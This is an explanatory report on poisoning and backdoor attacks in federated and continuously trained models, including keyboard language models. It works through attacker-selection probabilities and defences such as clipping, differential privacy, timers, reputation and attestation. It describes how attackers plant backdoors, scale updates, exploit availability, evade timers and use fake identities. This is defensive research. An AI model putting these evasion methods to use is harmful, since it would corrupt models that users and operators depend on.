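# Malicious participants in models that keep learning after deployment

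## How a model goes on learning after release, and where outsiders enter

Most machine-learning models are trained before release, and their parameters (the numbers that determine their output) then stay fixed. Some deployed models keep training, however, partly on data from outsiders such as phone owners, partner organisations, or users whose clicks and corrections the operator feeds back into the model. The operator cannot vouch for all of these outsiders. A malicious participant whose first attempt fails can try again after the model's release, unlike someone who tampers with an ordinary training set.

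Researchers have studied this problem mostly in federated learning, which trains one shared model from updates that many participants compute on their own devices or servers, without collecting their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type is private but is also the best training material for a keyboard that suggests the next word. They listed participants that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of deployment, but left them outside the scope of their work. Google now trains models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, name Apple, groups of hospitals and groups of banks among the other users.

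### One round of training

Federated training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server selects *m* of the *N* participants, normally at random from those that currently qualify (a phone may qualify only while plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi). It sends them the current model. Each selected participant trains the model on its own data and sends back the change. The server averages the changes. It then adds the average to the shared model, which it sends to the participants selected in the next round.

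The usual way of averaging gives more weight to participants with more data:

$$G^{r+1} = G^{r} + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,\bigl(L_i^{r+1} - G^{r}\bigr)$$

*G^r* stands for the shared model's parameters at the start of round *r*, and *G^(r+1)* for its parameters at the end of the round. *S* is the set of *m* selected participants. *L_i^(r+1)* is participant *i*'s local model after training, so the term in brackets is that participant's update. *n_i* is the number of training examples participant *i* used, and *n_S* is the total for all participants in *S*.

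For example, a single parameter might start at 0.50, with three selected participants holding 100, 100 and 200 examples. Their local training moves the parameter to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.46, so their updates are +0.02, +0.04 and −0.04. Weighting each update by the participant's share of the examples (a quarter, a quarter and a half) gives a new shared value of 0.495.

The size of the whole population, *N*, affects how often the server picks a given participant, but it does not appear in the formula. Once picked, a participant shares the round with only *m* − 1 others. The formula also doesn't limit the size of an update, so a participant who submits very large numbers can outweigh the rest.

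The settings differ greatly in scale. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical populations of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in a round. McMahan and colleagues select only a fraction of devices because adding more brings diminishing returns. When the participants are organisations, there are usually two to a hundred of them. They are nearly always available, and each may take part in every round. If all participants have equal amounts of data, one of 5,000 phones has 0.02 per cent of the weight in the average, while one of four organisations has 25 per cent.

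Outsiders enter at the local training step. The server sends out a program and gets back a list of numbers, but it cannot see the data or the computation that produced them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who controls everything on a compromised device, including the numbers it submits, and can change tactics from round to round, but does not control the server or honest participants. In the pseudocode that Google's engineers published in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the device also supplies the weight *n_i*. To guard against botnets, Google requires each phone to present a token attesting to the integrity of its software, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023). The token offers little assurance about what someone types into that software.

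### Why operators train past convergence

A model has converged when further honest training changes its accuracy little. On phones, convergence usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to Avent and colleagues. Participants' habits differ, so they still send updates after convergence, but these updates point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average. If people's behaviour did not change, the operator could stop training once the model converged.

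The text people type keeps changing after a model is released. New names and slang appear, a keyboard gains users in a region whose dialect was rare in its training data, and holiday greetings come and go each year. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) gives an example of a model without fresh data. Privacy rules had limited the user data behind the SwiftKey keyboard to 2018 or earlier, so its model could not have learned the word "Covid" from its users. Its developers then trained new models on recent typing with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person.

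How quickly a model goes stale depends on its task. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) write in *Monolith*, which describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, that linguistic patterns "barely develop in a time scale of centuries" while a user's interests can shift within a minute. They understate how fast vocabulary changes, but they seem right that interests change faster, and a recommender for short videos needs fresh data far sooner than a model that predicts words on a keyboard. The pressure to retrain is still general. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites industrial reports that staleness is a primary cause of falling performance and that operators retrain on a fixed schedule because it is predictable. Training that continues like this after convergence and release is called continuous training.

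### Three life cycles

Operators differ in how long they let outsiders contribute and in how soon a contribution reaches users.

Some projects train a model once and then freeze it. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which four supercomputers at US national laboratories adapted a language model with seven billion parameters to chemistry tasks, each site using its own share of the data. The run ended after eight rounds, during which the model's loss on test data (a measure of its error) fell from 1.39 to 0.37. A malicious site could have made only eight contributions, but each would have counted heavily because so few sites took part.

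Gboard has followed another pattern, in which training runs in the background and users receive only tested snapshots. Zhang and colleagues report that hundreds to thousands of phones take part in each round, and that after enough rounds Google compresses the resulting model, evaluates its quality and rolls it out. The versions that phones download during training never make live suggestions. Avent and colleagues add that a candidate model normally goes through manual checks, a trial against the previous model on some devices, and a staged release, so the operator can withdraw a bad model before it affects many people. A malicious contribution can therefore harm users only if its effect lasts through the remaining rounds and the resulting model passes the tests.

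The interval between snapshots ranges from months to hours. Google needed two months to train one English model for Gboard and three weeks for a later one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into training signal and can release a new version every five hours. This is still a snapshot cycle, because Cursor runs each version through a set of tests before releasing it.

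Large recommenders commonly update the served model directly. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the general practice in the industry as a batch phase, which brings the model towards convergence on stored data, followed by a streaming phase on new user interactions. Monolith continues training after deployment on clicks and likes as they come in. It copies the newly trained parameters for individual users and items to the serving machines at intervals of minutes, and the change affects users at once. It copies the rest of the network less often. According to *TAGR* (2026), an advertising system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which serves more than 400 million people a day, also trains continually and periodically copies its parameters to the serving machines. Outsiders in these systems submit behaviour instead of computed updates, but what they submit affects other users much more directly.

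In the system Gboard recently adopted, described by Daly and colleagues, phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training data once, and protected hardware on Google's servers, which runs only approved programs, carries out all the training rounds. Google still calls this federated learning because its staff cannot read the data. The change was meant to strengthen privacy and include a larger share of phones in training, but it also limits what a malicious phone can do. Such a phone can still supply false data, but it can no longer submit arbitrary numbers as its update, and data that arrives after training has begun has no effect on that run.

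### The claim that an attacker always has another chance

The central worry about continuous training is that a malicious participant "always has an opportunity to be selected and influence the global model", as Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos (2022) write in *PerDoor*. They explain that learning does not stop at convergence, because participants keep updating the model throughout its deployment. Their wording almost exactly follows that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who add that only the model's lifetime limits the number of chances.

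The sentence joins two claims that rest on different evidence: that chances recur, and that they do damage.

If devices are selected at random and training continues, an attacker can expect to be selected again. The weaker premise is that training continues. Gboard, the best-documented federated system, trains in runs that end. One took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, another more than 8,600 rounds over 85 days. An attacker gets new chances whenever Google starts another run, but earlier gains carry over only if the new run starts from the old model. Zhang and colleagues describe starting some runs from a model pre-trained on public web text, which would contain nothing from an attacker's earlier phones. Avent and colleagues also expect a given phone to take part only once in a training task, so repeated chances go more to someone who controls many devices, or who waits through many runs, than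 to the owner of a single phone. "Always" is too strong for federated keyboards as Google runs them. It fits the recommenders better, although neither *PerDoor* nor the earlier paper is about them.

Experiments have tested whether an attacker who gets a chance to take part does damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues included a plain attack as a baseline, in which the attacker trained on poisoned data and submitted the result. Averaging cancelled most of the contribution, and the rest soon faded. To plant a behaviour in a single round, they had to scale up the malicious update until it outweighed everyone else's. Alam and colleagues designed their attack to last because ordinary ones fade once the attacker drops out. They tested it on 100 simulated participants, ten in each round, with a standard set of small images. Results at that scale show that lasting damage is possible, but not how likely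 it is among millions of phones.

### What attackers aim for, and how researchers measure it

In untargeted poisoning, malicious contributions lower the model's overall accuracy. A keyboard, for example, would start offering poor suggestions to everyone, and its operator would probably notice.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while accuracy on other inputs stays normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Both backdoors worked on unaltered inputs, but others require the attacker to add a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels.

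Researchers report two numbers. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the fraction of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. If an attacker wants a classifier to label striped cars as birds, and it does so for 180 of 200 striped cars while labelling 920 of 1,000 clean images correctly, the attack success rate is 90 per cent and main-task accuracy is 92 per cent, so an operator who measures only main-task accuracy would not notice the attack.

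A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the simple poisoning attack scored 10 per cent, which was a complete failure because a tenth of the pictures were birds anyway.

### Four basic defences

Norm clipping scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 15, an update of size 60 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and an update of size 14 passes unchanged. Clipping therefore stops one participant from dominating a round, but it does not change a malicious update that stays under the limit. In the scheme that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, the server announced the limit to every participant.

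To filter outlying updates, the server compares the updates in a round and discards those that lie far from the others. But honest people can also send unusual updates, and federated learning exists partly to learn from them. A related method, taking the median of the updates instead of the mean, lowered the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent with no attacker present.

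Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of participants' updates to the server. This protects participants' privacy from the operator, but it also rules out any filter that has to inspect individual updates. Google uses it in production for Gboard language models and for text selection on Android, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024).

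User-level differential privacy guarantees that the finished model would be almost the same whether or not any one participant had contributed. Training achieves this by clipping each update and adding random noise to the average. Google has launched more than thirty Gboard language models with such a guarantee. The guarantee also limits how much an attacker who controls one participant can change the model, but the limit loosens as the attacker gains more participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that settings strict enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

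## How often random selection picks an attacker

Suppose the server selects participants uniformly at random in every round. Attacker opportunity, the number of attacker contributions that the server selects over a given period, then depends on four numbers: the population *N*, the number *b* of participants the attacker controls, the number *m* of participants the server selects per round, and the number *R* of rounds. Real systems depart from uniform selection, but the uniform case shows how attacker opportunity grows over time.

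### A single round

The server picks *m* different participants, so the number of attackers among them, *X*, follows the hypergeometric distribution. This is the rule for drawing a handful of balls from a bag without putting any back:

$$\Pr(X = x) = \frac{\binom{b}{x}\binom{N-b}{m-x}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The symbol in the denominator stands for the number of ways to choose *m* participants from *N*. The numerator is the number of selections with exactly *x* attackers, which is the number of ways to choose *x* of the attacker's *b* participants times the number of ways to fill the remaining places with honest ones. On average, a round includes *mb/N* attackers.

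The chance *p* that a round includes at least one attacker is one minus the chance that it includes none:

$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-b}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, give an example with 100 participants, 5 of them malicious, and 20 picked at random each round. The first malicious participant misses a round with probability 80/100. If the first misses, the second misses with probability 79/99, and so on down to 76/96 for the fifth. Multiplying the five fractions gives a probability of 0.319 that all five miss the round, so at least one attacker takes part in about 68 per cent of rounds.

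The average is exactly one attacker per round, but the number varies. About 32 per cent of rounds have none, 42 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more. These probabilities stay the same in the threat that Gabrielli and colleagues study, where the attacker takes over different participants from round to round, because the formula uses only the number of attackers.

### Many rounds

If rounds are independent, the chance that *R* of them pass without any attacker is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *R* times. The chance that at least one attacker has taken part by then is

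$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

In the small example, the chance of having picked an attacker at least once reaches 90 per cent after two rounds, 97 per cent after three and 99.7 per cent after five. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) shows that any *p* above zero eventually brings this chance close to 100 per cent. To this extent, the claim that an attacker always has another chance is correct.

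The chance *p* of picking an attacker in a given round is smallest when the server picks only one participant, because it then equals the proportion of participants who are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) considers this case. If a tenth of participants are malicious, the chance of getting through 50 rounds without picking an attacker is still only 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5 per cent. An attacker picked alone also controls that round's entire update.

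Maric and Abbas warn that the assumption of independence between rounds may fail in satellite networks. Orbits and weather determine which participants can connect, so one round's participants resemble the last round's. Phones that qualify only while charging could show a similar pattern. In the extreme case, the server in the small example would draw 20 participants once and use them in every round. The chance of having an attacker among them would then stay at 68 per cent however long training went on.

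The expected number of malicious contributions is *R* × *mb/N* whether or not rounds are independent, as long as each participant's chance of selection is *m/N* in every round. If the 20 participants were selected at random once and kept for all 50 rounds, the average would still be 50 malicious contributions, but about 32 per cent of runs would have none, 42 per cent would have exactly 50, and 26 per cent would have 100 or more.

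### A population the size of a keyboard's

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a target of 6,500 phones per round for Google's keyboard. It also discusses a small population of about one million phones and a run of 3,000 rounds. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of the million phones, a compromised share of 0.01 per cent.

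Each compromised phone misses a given round with probability 0.9935. The probability that all 100 miss it is 0.9935 to the power 100, or about 0.52, so a round has about a 48 per cent chance of including at least one attacker. Rounds include 0.65 attackers on average, which gives 1,950 malicious contributions over the run. If selection is random and independent, the total will rarely differ from 1,950 by more than about 90.

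A single compromised phone in this population would be selected 19.5 times on average. Xu and colleagues estimate that the populations for Gboard's various languages range from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. In a population of 16.6 million, the same phone would be selected only about 1.2 times on average in 3,000 rounds, with about a 69 per cent chance of taking part at least once. Google also sets timers that keep a phone from returning too soon, so repeat selections are rarer than uniform selection implies.

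A larger population protects the model only if the number of compromised phones doesn't grow in proportion. One hundred phones among 16.6 million would make about 117 contributions instead of 1,950. But if the attacker controls 0.01 per cent of the larger population, or 1,660 phones, the expected total is again 1,950. The average number of attackers per round is the compromised share times *m*, so population size matters only if it changes that share.

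### More chances, the same share

The next table follows the run with one million phones, 100 of them compromised.

| Rounds so far | Chance that an attacker has taken part | Expected malicious contributions | All contributions | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.65 | 6,500 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 6.5 | 65,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 65 | 650,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 1,950 | 19.5 million | 0.01% |

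The chance that an attacker has taken part is already close to its maximum after the first ten rounds, so it is not very informative after that. The number of malicious contributions keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, but so does the number of honest ones, so the malicious share stays at 0.01 per cent. Picking more phones per round doesn't change this share either, because it adds attackers and honest participants in the same proportion.

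Even if an attacker's share of contributions stays constant, its influence can grow, because after convergence honest updates mostly cancel, whereas the attacker can push in the same direction every time. Suppose every contribution moves a single parameter by one step of equal size, and honest steps go up or down at random. The 19.5 million honest steps would typically leave a net movement of about 4,400 steps (the square root of their number). The attacker's 1,950 steps would all go the same way, so 0.01 per cent of the contributions would move the parameter nearly half as far as all the others combined. The attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the net honest movement grows only with the square root of that number, so the two would be equal after about 15,000 rounds.

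This comparison leaves out how honest training corrects changes that make predictions worse. If each round of honest training removed 1 per cent of the remaining malicious effect, the effect would level off at the equivalent of 65 fresh contributions (0.65 divided by 0.01). It would get most of the way there within 300 rounds, and thousands of further rounds would add almost nothing. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but long exposure causes growing damage only if malicious effects accumulate faster than they fade.

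### Rounds with unusually many attackers

Long training also raises the chance that attackers will be heavily over-represented in at least one round. Defences such as the median work only while honest participants form a majority of the round, so an attacker who controls a small share of the population could wait for a round when its participants happen to be the majority.

The formula for many rounds applies here too, with *p* now standing for the chance that a round contains too many attackers for the defence. *FedVal* (2023) considers a population in which 10 per cent of participants are malicious, a server that picks 30 per round, and a defence that holds while no more than 40 per cent of a round is malicious. Thirteen attackers among the 30 would break it. The chance of that is about 2.3 in a million per round, or 0.7 per cent over 3,000 rounds. However, the calculation printed in *FedVal*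 starts from nine attackers, which is 30 per cent of the round. If nine were enough to break the defence, the chance per round would rise to 0.2 per cent and at least one bad round in 3,000 would be almost certain, so a fairly small difference in what a defence tolerates can greatly change the risk over a long run.

Allouah and colleagues turned the question around and asked how many participants the server must pick to keep attackers in the minority in every round. Writing *ε* for the compromised share *b/N* and *q* for the desired confidence, they proved that this number is enough:

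$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4R/(1-q)\bigr)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The half brackets mean rounding up. *D* measures how far the compromised share of the population is from one half, so it shrinks to zero as the attacker approaches a majority. For 150 participants, 15 of them malicious, *D* is about 0.51. To be 99 per cent sure of an honest majority in every round, the server must pick 26 participants per round over 500 rounds, or 29 over 1,500 rounds.

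The number of participants the server must pick each round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so training for three times as many rounds requires just three more participants per round. When Allouah and colleagues made 30 of the 150 participants malicious and trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 500 rounds, training failed whenever the server picked fewer than 30 participants per round.

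Rounds that happen to include unusually many attackers are therefore a problem for small samples and large compromised shares. They hardly matter in the keyboard example. There is about a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the 3,000 rounds would include five or more attackers, but five phones are less than 0.08 per cent of the 6,500 in a round. Even if all 100 compromised phones were selected for the same round, they would make up only about 1.5 per cent of it.

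### How experiments schedule their attackers

Researchers who simulate attacks have to decide when the attackers take part. With random sampling, they mark a fixed set of participants as malicious and let the server draw from everyone, so the number of attackers per round follows the hypergeometric distribution. With a fixed frequency, they skip the draw and insert one attacker every *f* rounds. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, set the interval so that both methods give the same expected number of malicious contributions:

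$$f = \frac{1}{\varepsilon m}$$

Sun and colleagues compared random selection with attacks at a fixed frequency, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 participants per round. The attackers tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. In the fixed-frequency attacks, one attacker took part in every round when 3.3 per cent of participants were compromised, and in every tenth round when 0.33 per cent were. The two methods gave similar results at both percentages, though fixed-frequency attacks were slightly more effective.

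The uneven arrival of attackers probably explains the difference. At the higher share, random sampling leaves about 37 per cent of rounds without an attacker and puts two or more in about 26 per cent. Attackers in the same round split one malicious update between them, so the additional attackers added little. At the lower share, random sampling sometimes leaves long gaps between attacks, which give honest training more time to undo the last one. After any given round, there is a 14 per cent chance that the next 20 rounds contain no attacker.

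Sun and colleagues used a fixed frequency for the rest of their experiments, partly to give the attacker that small advantage and partly because it shows clearly which rounds contained an attack. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) adds that results vary less between trials, making attacks easier to compare. Yoo and Kwak accept that random sampling is more realistic, but they justify a fixed frequency on the grounds that the wait for an attacker roughly follows a geometric distribution, as does the number of die rolls needed to get a six. This holds when attackers are a small part of the population and a round rarely has more than one. In the keyboard example, some rounds have several attackers, so the average wait for a round with an attacker is about 2.1 rounds, while *f* is about 1.5.

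A fixed attack frequency can also represent a compromised share smaller than one participant. Yoo and Kwak simulated 100 participants, ten per round, and represented a compromised share of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of a participant, by attacking once every 100 rounds. They extended training to 200 rounds to give the attacker more opportunity, but this still allowed only about two attacks. The backdoor nevertheless worked more than 90 per cent of the time when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attack altered only the model's internal representation of a rare word, which honest participants almost never change, so their updates did little to weaken the backdoor.

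Whether an attack appears to work can depend on how often attackers are assumed to be selected. Yoo and Kwak also tested an earlier attack that splits a backdoor's trigger among several attackers. The original experiments inserted attackers every round or two so that the effect would show quickly. Yoo and Kwak assumed a 1 per cent share of attackers, which meant one attacker every ten rounds, and the backdoor did not last through training. They suggest that the model forgot it during the longer gaps.

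Both methods remain in use. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes them as the two standard choices and adopts a fixed pool of compromised participants. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for comparing backdoor attacks, mainly uses random sampling because it is more practical. However, it assumes that 10 per cent of participants are compromised, so its scenario is not realistic in every respect.

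The interval between malicious selections in a large system can also mislead when it is reused in a small simulation. An attacker who controls 100 phones in a million would have one selected about every round and a half, at Google's 6,500 picks per round. In a simulation with 30 participants per round, the same interval would give the attacker about 2.2 per cent of all contributions instead of 0.01 per cent. Assuming equal amounts of data, each malicious update would also have one thirtieth of the weight in its round instead of one part in 6,500, which makes it more than 200 times as influential. An attacker in the large system could try to compensate by submitting a much larger update, but norm clipping would limit its size.

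## Selection rules in real systems and how they change an attacker's share

If a server selects participants uniformly at random, an attacker's expected share of the contributions equals its share of the participants. Real systems rarely select this way. Phones are often unavailable, participating organisations usually all take part in every round, and some servers prefer participants with a good record. These conditions can make an attacker's share of the contributions larger or smaller than its share of the participants.

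### Phones that qualify more often

Google's server can only choose among phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and a phone stops training if any of these conditions lapses. The server picks at random among the phones connected at the time and tells the others when to try again, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*. Apple sets the same three conditions and admits only devices that are opted in to its data collection programme, according to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021). *FLINT* (2023), which describes a platform for adding federated learning to existing services, does not require devices to be charging when they train small models, but recommends a battery level above 80 per cent for a demanding one.

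A phone that always meets the conditions gets more chances than one that meets them only at night. Suppose honest phones qualify for a fraction *h* of the time and compromised phones for a fraction *c*, spread evenly over the day. With *b* compromised phones in a population of *N*, the attacker's expected share of contributions is

$$\frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (N-b)\,h}$$

In the keyboard example, the attacker controlled 100 phones in a million. If honest phones qualify for eight hours a day and the attacker's phones qualify all day, the attacker's share rises from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, and the average round includes 1.95 of its phones instead of 0.65. When the attacker controls few phones, its share grows by a factor of roughly *c* divided by *h*, which is three in this case.

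The number of honest phones that qualify varies through the day. In a mostly American population, Google saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest. If 400,000 honest phones were connected at the busiest hour and 100,000 at the quietest, an attacker's 100 permanently connected phones would make up 0.025 per cent of the total at the busiest hour and 0.1 per cent at the quietest. The larger share at quiet hours is less useful to an attacker than it appears, because a round cannot start until enough phones have connected, as Avent and colleagues point out.

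Daly and colleagues measured how uneven participation was in the older Gboard system. While Google trained a Japanese model for 3,000 rounds, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. They explain that the server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were. At 6,500 phones per round, the run needed 19.5 million contributions, which uniform selection would have spread over about 42 per cent of the phones instead of 24 per cent.

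A phone's speed also affects how often it contributes. The server typically invites 30 per cent more phones than it needs and stops accepting updates once the reporting period ends. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reproduces production logs in which 75 per cent of training sessions succeeded, 22 per cent finished but reported too late, and 2 per cent broke off. A phone that always reported in time would therefore contribute about a third more often than the average phone with the same number of invitations.

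Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested how much damage malicious participants can do by being available more often. They simulated 50 participants, with five selected per round, for 200 rounds, using two standard sets of small images. Malicious participants relabelled one class of their own training images as another, such as dogs as cats, and otherwise trained normally. The measure of damage was recall, the percentage of images in the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly.

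Tolpegin and colleagues had the attackers join only from round 75, when accuracy was improving more slowly, and set the probability that a malicious participant would fill each place in a round at values from 0.6 to 0.9. They averaged recall over the last 125 rounds and over three runs. When at least 10 per cent of participants were malicious, recall fell by more than 20 percentage points in some settings, and it fell furthest at a probability of 0.9. When 10 per cent of participants were malicious but had no extra availability, the model's final recall for dogs fell by about 8 points.

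With fewer than 10 per cent malicious participants, the probability made little difference because the simulation was small. Two per cent of 50 participants is one participant, who would take part in about 99 per cent of rounds even at a probability of 0.6, and a higher probability could not add a second attacker.

The settings were also more extreme than charging habits alone would produce. Attackers who made up 10 per cent of participants would have to be available about 13 times as often as honest participants to fill 60 per cent of the places, and about 80 times as often to fill 90 per cent. If they were available four times as often, they would fill about 31 per cent. The experiment shows that availability can make an attack much worse when the attacker controls a tenth of the participants, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who controls 0.01 per cent.

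### A few organisations or millions of phones

Organisations usually all join every round, rather than being selected at random. A malicious hospital would therefore make 50 contributions in 50 rounds, each with a large weight, whereas a phone in Gboard's largest population could expect to make about one contribution in 3,000 rounds. This is why Avent and colleagues say that an attacker who controls one participant may be insignificant among devices but could have an "enormous impact" among organisations.

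Regular participation also gives an attacker better information. An organisation receives every version of the model, so it can see what its last contribution achieved and adjust the next one. A phone receives the current model only when the server picks it, and that copy is soon out of date. Avent and colleagues note that adapting generally matters only to participants who can contribute more than once. An attacker who controls many phones can partly make up for this by using the model one phone receives in an early round to guide what another phone sends in a later one.

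Organisations are easier to hold to account, however, because the server can identify and authenticate them and their contracts can include penalties for misbehaviour. Phones take part anonymously, so an operator has to rely on rules that apply to all of them.

### Limits on how often a phone can return

One such rule is Gboard's timer, which stops a phone from taking part again for a set period after it contributes. Xu and colleagues introduced the timer for privacy, because differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee when the same phone contributes many times or at short intervals.

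The longest gap the server could guarantee between a phone's turns is the number of phones divided by the number it needs per round. Every phone would then take a turn before any phone returned. For the model trained on Spanish in Spain, Google estimated a population of 4.21 million phones and needed 6,500 per round, so the maximum gap was about 647 rounds. With a 24-hour timer, the shortest gap was 313 rounds, so the most frequent participant could contribute about twice as often as the average phone.

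Google later lengthened the timer. The next table covers four of the models that followed. Its last column shows total contributions divided by Google's rough estimate of the population.

| Model | Timer (hours) | Rounds | Shortest gap (rounds) | Longest possible gap (rounds) | Most contributions by one phone | Average per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 48 | 530 | 54 | 127 | 8 | 4.2 |
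| Spanish (Spain) | 144 | 1,900 | 526 | 647 | 3 | 2.9 |
| English (India) | 96 | 1,290 | 170 | 1,187 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 144 | 3,600 | 909 | 2,553 | 3 | 1.4 |

For the new Spanish model, the timer nearly removed the advantage of phones that were always available. One hundred compromised phones that each contributed three times would have supplied 0.0024 per cent of all contributions, the same as their share of the population. The Indian model had a larger population and a shorter timer, so a phone that returned whenever it could might contribute more than five times as often as the average. Google could have removed this advantage with a longer timer, but Xu and colleagues found it hard to choose the right period because the speed of training varies.

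A timer limits how often each phone can contribute, but it applies to each phone separately, so an attacker with 1,000 compromised phones could still make ten times as many contributions as one with 100.

The timer also runs on the phone, and Google's privacy guarantee covers only "well-behaved" phones. The timer restrains a malicious phone only if its owner cannot alter the software. Apple's system has a similar problem, because each device decides at random whether to take part in a task, using a sampling rate that the server publishes with it. If the rate were 1 per cent, a device that ignored the draw could take part up to 100 times as often as an honest one. Apple removes device identifiers from the results it logs, which protects users but makes repeat contributions harder to spot. Both companies therefore rely on checks that the device and its software are genuine.

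### Selection by usefulness or reputation

Many researchers have proposed choosing the most useful participants instead of selecting them at random. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the server asks each participant for a value, such as its expected training time, and uses these values to choose who takes part. One such method skips slow participants and can halve the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

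The selection procedure can also reduce attackers' influence. In one method that Németh and colleagues review, the server tests each participant's model on its own data and gives less weight to models with low accuracy. Performance held up even when 10 of 50 participants sent malicious updates. The method works better against untargeted poisoning than against backdoors.

When a selection rule rewards certain behaviour, attackers can adopt that behaviour to get selected. If participants calculate their own value, an attacker can report a false one. Németh and colleagues warn that malicious participants may change their behaviour or their data to look more attractive. Their example is a rule that prefers small updates. An attacker who introduces a backdoor very gradually would send small updates, so the server would choose that attacker over honest participants.

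Reputation systems select participants by their past behaviour instead of a value they report. The server counts how many of each participant's updates its filters accepted as honest and how many they flagged as malicious, and prefers participants with good records. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that earlier systems looked only at the overall record, so an attacker could earn the server's trust with good updates and keep being selected after turning malicious.

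Wan and colleagues therefore keep two records for each participant, one covering its whole history and one covering the last ten times it took part. The server uses whichever record is worse. It draws a selection probability from a Beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, with this average:

$$\frac{\alpha + B}{\alpha + B + \beta + M}$$

*B* is the number of updates that the filters classified as honest, and *M* is the number they classified as malicious. *α* and *β* are starting values that determine how the server treats a participant without a record.

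Suppose both starting values are 1, and a participant sends 90 honest updates followed by 10 malicious ones, all judged correctly. Its average selection probability would be 89 per cent based on its whole record but 8 per cent based on its last ten updates, so the new rule almost excludes it.

The rule is much weaker against an attacker who misbehaves only occasionally. A participant who sends a malicious update every tenth time would still have an average selection probability of 83 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for one with a clean recent record. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also depends directly on how well the filters work. If the filters miss a malicious update, it counts as good behaviour and improves the attacker's reputation. Their full defence improved accuracy by 30 per cent over existing ones, but it combines the selection rule with two filters and a method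 for correcting suspicious updates, so the figure does not measure the effect of selection alone.

To learn about the participants, the server also lets everyone take part in the first ten rounds, which gives each attacker ten early chances to get an update past the filters. That may be acceptable for a few dozen organisations. The method would not work for Gboard as it stands, because the server would have to recognise returning phones and inspect their individual updates, which anonymity and secure aggregation prevent. Most phones would also contribute too rarely to build a record of ten selections.

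### Fake identities and device attestation

In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, an attacker registers as many participants at once and gains more than any single participant could by gaming the rules. One thousand fake phones would make up roughly 0.12 per cent of the population of about 830,000 behind the model for Portugal. Timers would not help, because each fake phone would have its own. A reputation system would not help much either if an attacker with a bad record could return under a new name. Avent and colleagues add that fake participants are especially hard to detect in federated learning because the server cannot look at anyone's data.

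The obvious remedy is to check each participant's identity, which organisations can do. Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so it checks that each device and its software are genuine. Apple does too. This check, called attestation, makes it harder to simulate a thousand phones on one computer or to run altered software that ignores a timer. An attacker then needs real devices, which cost money.

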